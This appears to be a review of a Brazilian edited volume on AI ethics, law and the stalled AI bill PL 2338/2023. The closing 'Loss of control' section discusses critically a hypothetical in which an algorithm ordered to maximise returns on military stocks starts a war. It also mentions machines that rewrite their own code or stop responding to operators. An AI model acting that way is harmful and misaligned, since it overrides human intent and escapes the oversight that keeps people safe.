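Juliano Maranhão, Juliana Abrusio and Marco Almada share Arbix's concern about opacity but are wary of universal principles. They cite a survey by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center that mapped more than thirty sets of AI principles, not all of them consistent with one another. Vague principles can also become "ethics-washing", a substitute for rules that would protect people. The three authors prefer to work up from concrete cases in each sector. Accuracy may matter most in medicine, whereas in law it is more important that people can understand a decision.

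This suits a program built for one job but is harder to apply to a language model that drafts both medical notes and legal briefs. Rules for doctors and lawyers can govern how each uses the model, but somebody also has to make rules for the company that built it.

The second half of their chapter is about AI as a tool for courts and lawyers. Brazilian judges must give reasons for their decisions, and a model's prediction doesn't provide them. They describe a model by Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues that predicted with 79% accuracy whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. Another predicted with about 75% accuracy when judges on American appeal courts would disagree. Its best predictors were where the judges sat, how long their opinions were and how many precedents they cited. No court could defend a ruling on those grounds. The last two are not much use for forecasting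 either, since they exist only after the judges have written their opinions.

Maranhão, Abrusio and Almada propose a hybrid system in which machine learning finds the legally relevant facts in a document and a second program builds arguments from them. The second program would weigh the arguments on each side and give its conclusion with reasons. In a Brazilian abortion case, for example, a pregnancy that resulted from rape counts in favour of permission, and a procedure carried out by someone who was not a doctor counts against it. Programs of this second kind have existed for decades, but the need to enter facts by hand limited their use.

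The proposal is attractive because the stated reasons would determine the conclusion. A language model can write a fluent justification straight from the case file, but that justification may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The hybrid's weak point is the first stage. If the program misses a fact there, it will produce a well-argued decision based on incomplete facts.

### Agency without a will

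In her chapter on sociological theory, Veridiana Cordeiro analyzes algorithms using actor-network theory, which treats both objects and people as participants in social life. She argues that an algorithm has agency because it changes what people do, though it has no will. A navigation app may send a driver in São Paulo down risky streets that a local would avoid, and Facebook's reminders influence which parts of their past people remember. Cordeiro notes that this power has no clearly identifiable source. The theory describes such effects well but doesn't settle who should be held responsible for them.

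Elizabeth Nantes Cavalcante and Lucas Moscato distinguish between technical and legal autonomy in robots. A robot is autonomous in the technical sense if it can perceive its surroundings, plan, and act towards a goal without outside control. Legal autonomy is the power to create legal effects by an act of will, as when someone signs a contract.

Under Brazilian law, a person has legal personality from birth but can't exercise their rights alone until 18, and a company has legal personality without a body. A legal status for machines is therefore at least conceivable, and Cavalcante and Moscato cite a European Parliament report that recommended considering one, in the long run, for the most sophisticated robots. They argue that lawmakers must first establish how autonomous these machines are.

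Cavalcante and Moscato use a scale of autonomy from Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, which has four levels: controlled systems such as ordinary cars, supervised ones such as industrial machines, automatic ones such as lifts, and autonomous ones such as self-driving vehicles. They link greater autonomy to greater risk, but the scale doesn't support this, since a lift ranks above an ordinary car and is much safer.

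They also cite a study by Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds of delivery robots in a hospital, in which people gave more credit and more blame to robots that were more autonomous. The study is evidence of how people assign blame, not of who should pay compensation. A robot with legal status would need its own money to compensate anyone, and its manufacturer might use that status to avoid liability. Arbix's rule, under which designers become more responsible as their machines gain autonomy, avoids these problems and seems better for now. The European Union's later AI law did not create electronic persons.

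### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil's Senate took a similar view in its AI bill, PL 2338/2023, which places duties on those who develop, distribute and use AI systems and gives the systems no legal status. Maranhão was a member of the commission of jurists that prepared the original draft for the Senate in 2022.

The version of the bill that the Senate approved in 2024 has much in common with the book's proposals. It would set stricter duties for riskier systems, and people affected by a high-risk system could ask for an explanation, contest the decision and request a human review. Regulators in each sector would make rules for their own fields while the data protection authority coordinated them, which is close to what Maranhão, Abrusio and Almada recommend. The bill also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, in line with Arbix's wish to protect science. But it can't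 remove the technical obstacle described in both chapters, which is that a company's engineers may be unable to give an explanation the company owes a customer.

The bill has stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. In June, Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the Chamber's president had postponed the vote because deputies were still working on the text and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first. By mid-July, according to Startupi, the vote had been delayed until after the elections. *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (Senado Notícias, 2026) reported that the Chamber was still discussing the bill on 1 October, with 37 others attached to it. No report of a vote had appeared by early December.

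A separate bill on consumers' rights addresses some of the same issues. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), a congressional committee approved a version in June that would require transparency, human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination. These requirements are close to Arbix's demands, but the committee's approval doesn't make them law.

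Fernando Martins and Hugo Neri's chapter on startups and public policy deals with promoting AI rather than restraining it. The book's history chapter gives an example of what the state can do. It names farming as the one sector in which Brazil stands out in AI, and credits earlier research at Embrapa, a federal company founded in 1973, and at USP's agricultural school, around which a cluster of farm-technology firms has grown. Businesses in general had made less progress. A 2019 report by the consultancy IDC found that 15.3% of Brazil's medium and large organisations used AI. The farming example suggests that public research can produce results, but over decades, and in a field where Brazil already had large farms and a reason to improve them.

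### Loss of control

The chapters on ethics and law mention loss of control over advanced AI mostly in asides. Arbix mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the idea of machines that rewrite their own code until they threaten human existence. He calls such research more than polemical and leaves the subject for other work. He also says that humanity is very far from AI of this kind, a judgement that, like Cozman's similar one, looks less secure now that AI agents can work on their own.

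In a footnote, Coelho imagines an investor who tells an algorithm to get the highest possible return on shares in makers of military technology. The algorithm calculates that a war would raise the share price, and starts one by linking up with machines at strategic points around the world. Coelho remarks that the algorithm would be completely ethical in carrying out its orders. An algorithm could cause this harm without malice or consciousness if its goal left out most of what people care about. Coelho doesn't apply this lesson to his own advice that cars should "hit nothing", although a car could also follow that single instruction too literally, for instance by stopping in the middle of a motorway.

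Cavalcante and Moscato come closest to addressing the problem directly. They write that researchers worry more about machines making choices without human intervention than about how intelligent those machines are, and that robots' capacity to learn could become "infinite" unless ethical and legal standards keep it under constant review. They also report the European Parliament's view that AI may surpass human intellect in the long run. But the legal questions they discuss are mainly about status and liability. Liability gives a manufacturer a reason to be careful, but it doesn't provide a way to stop a machine that no longer responds to its operators.
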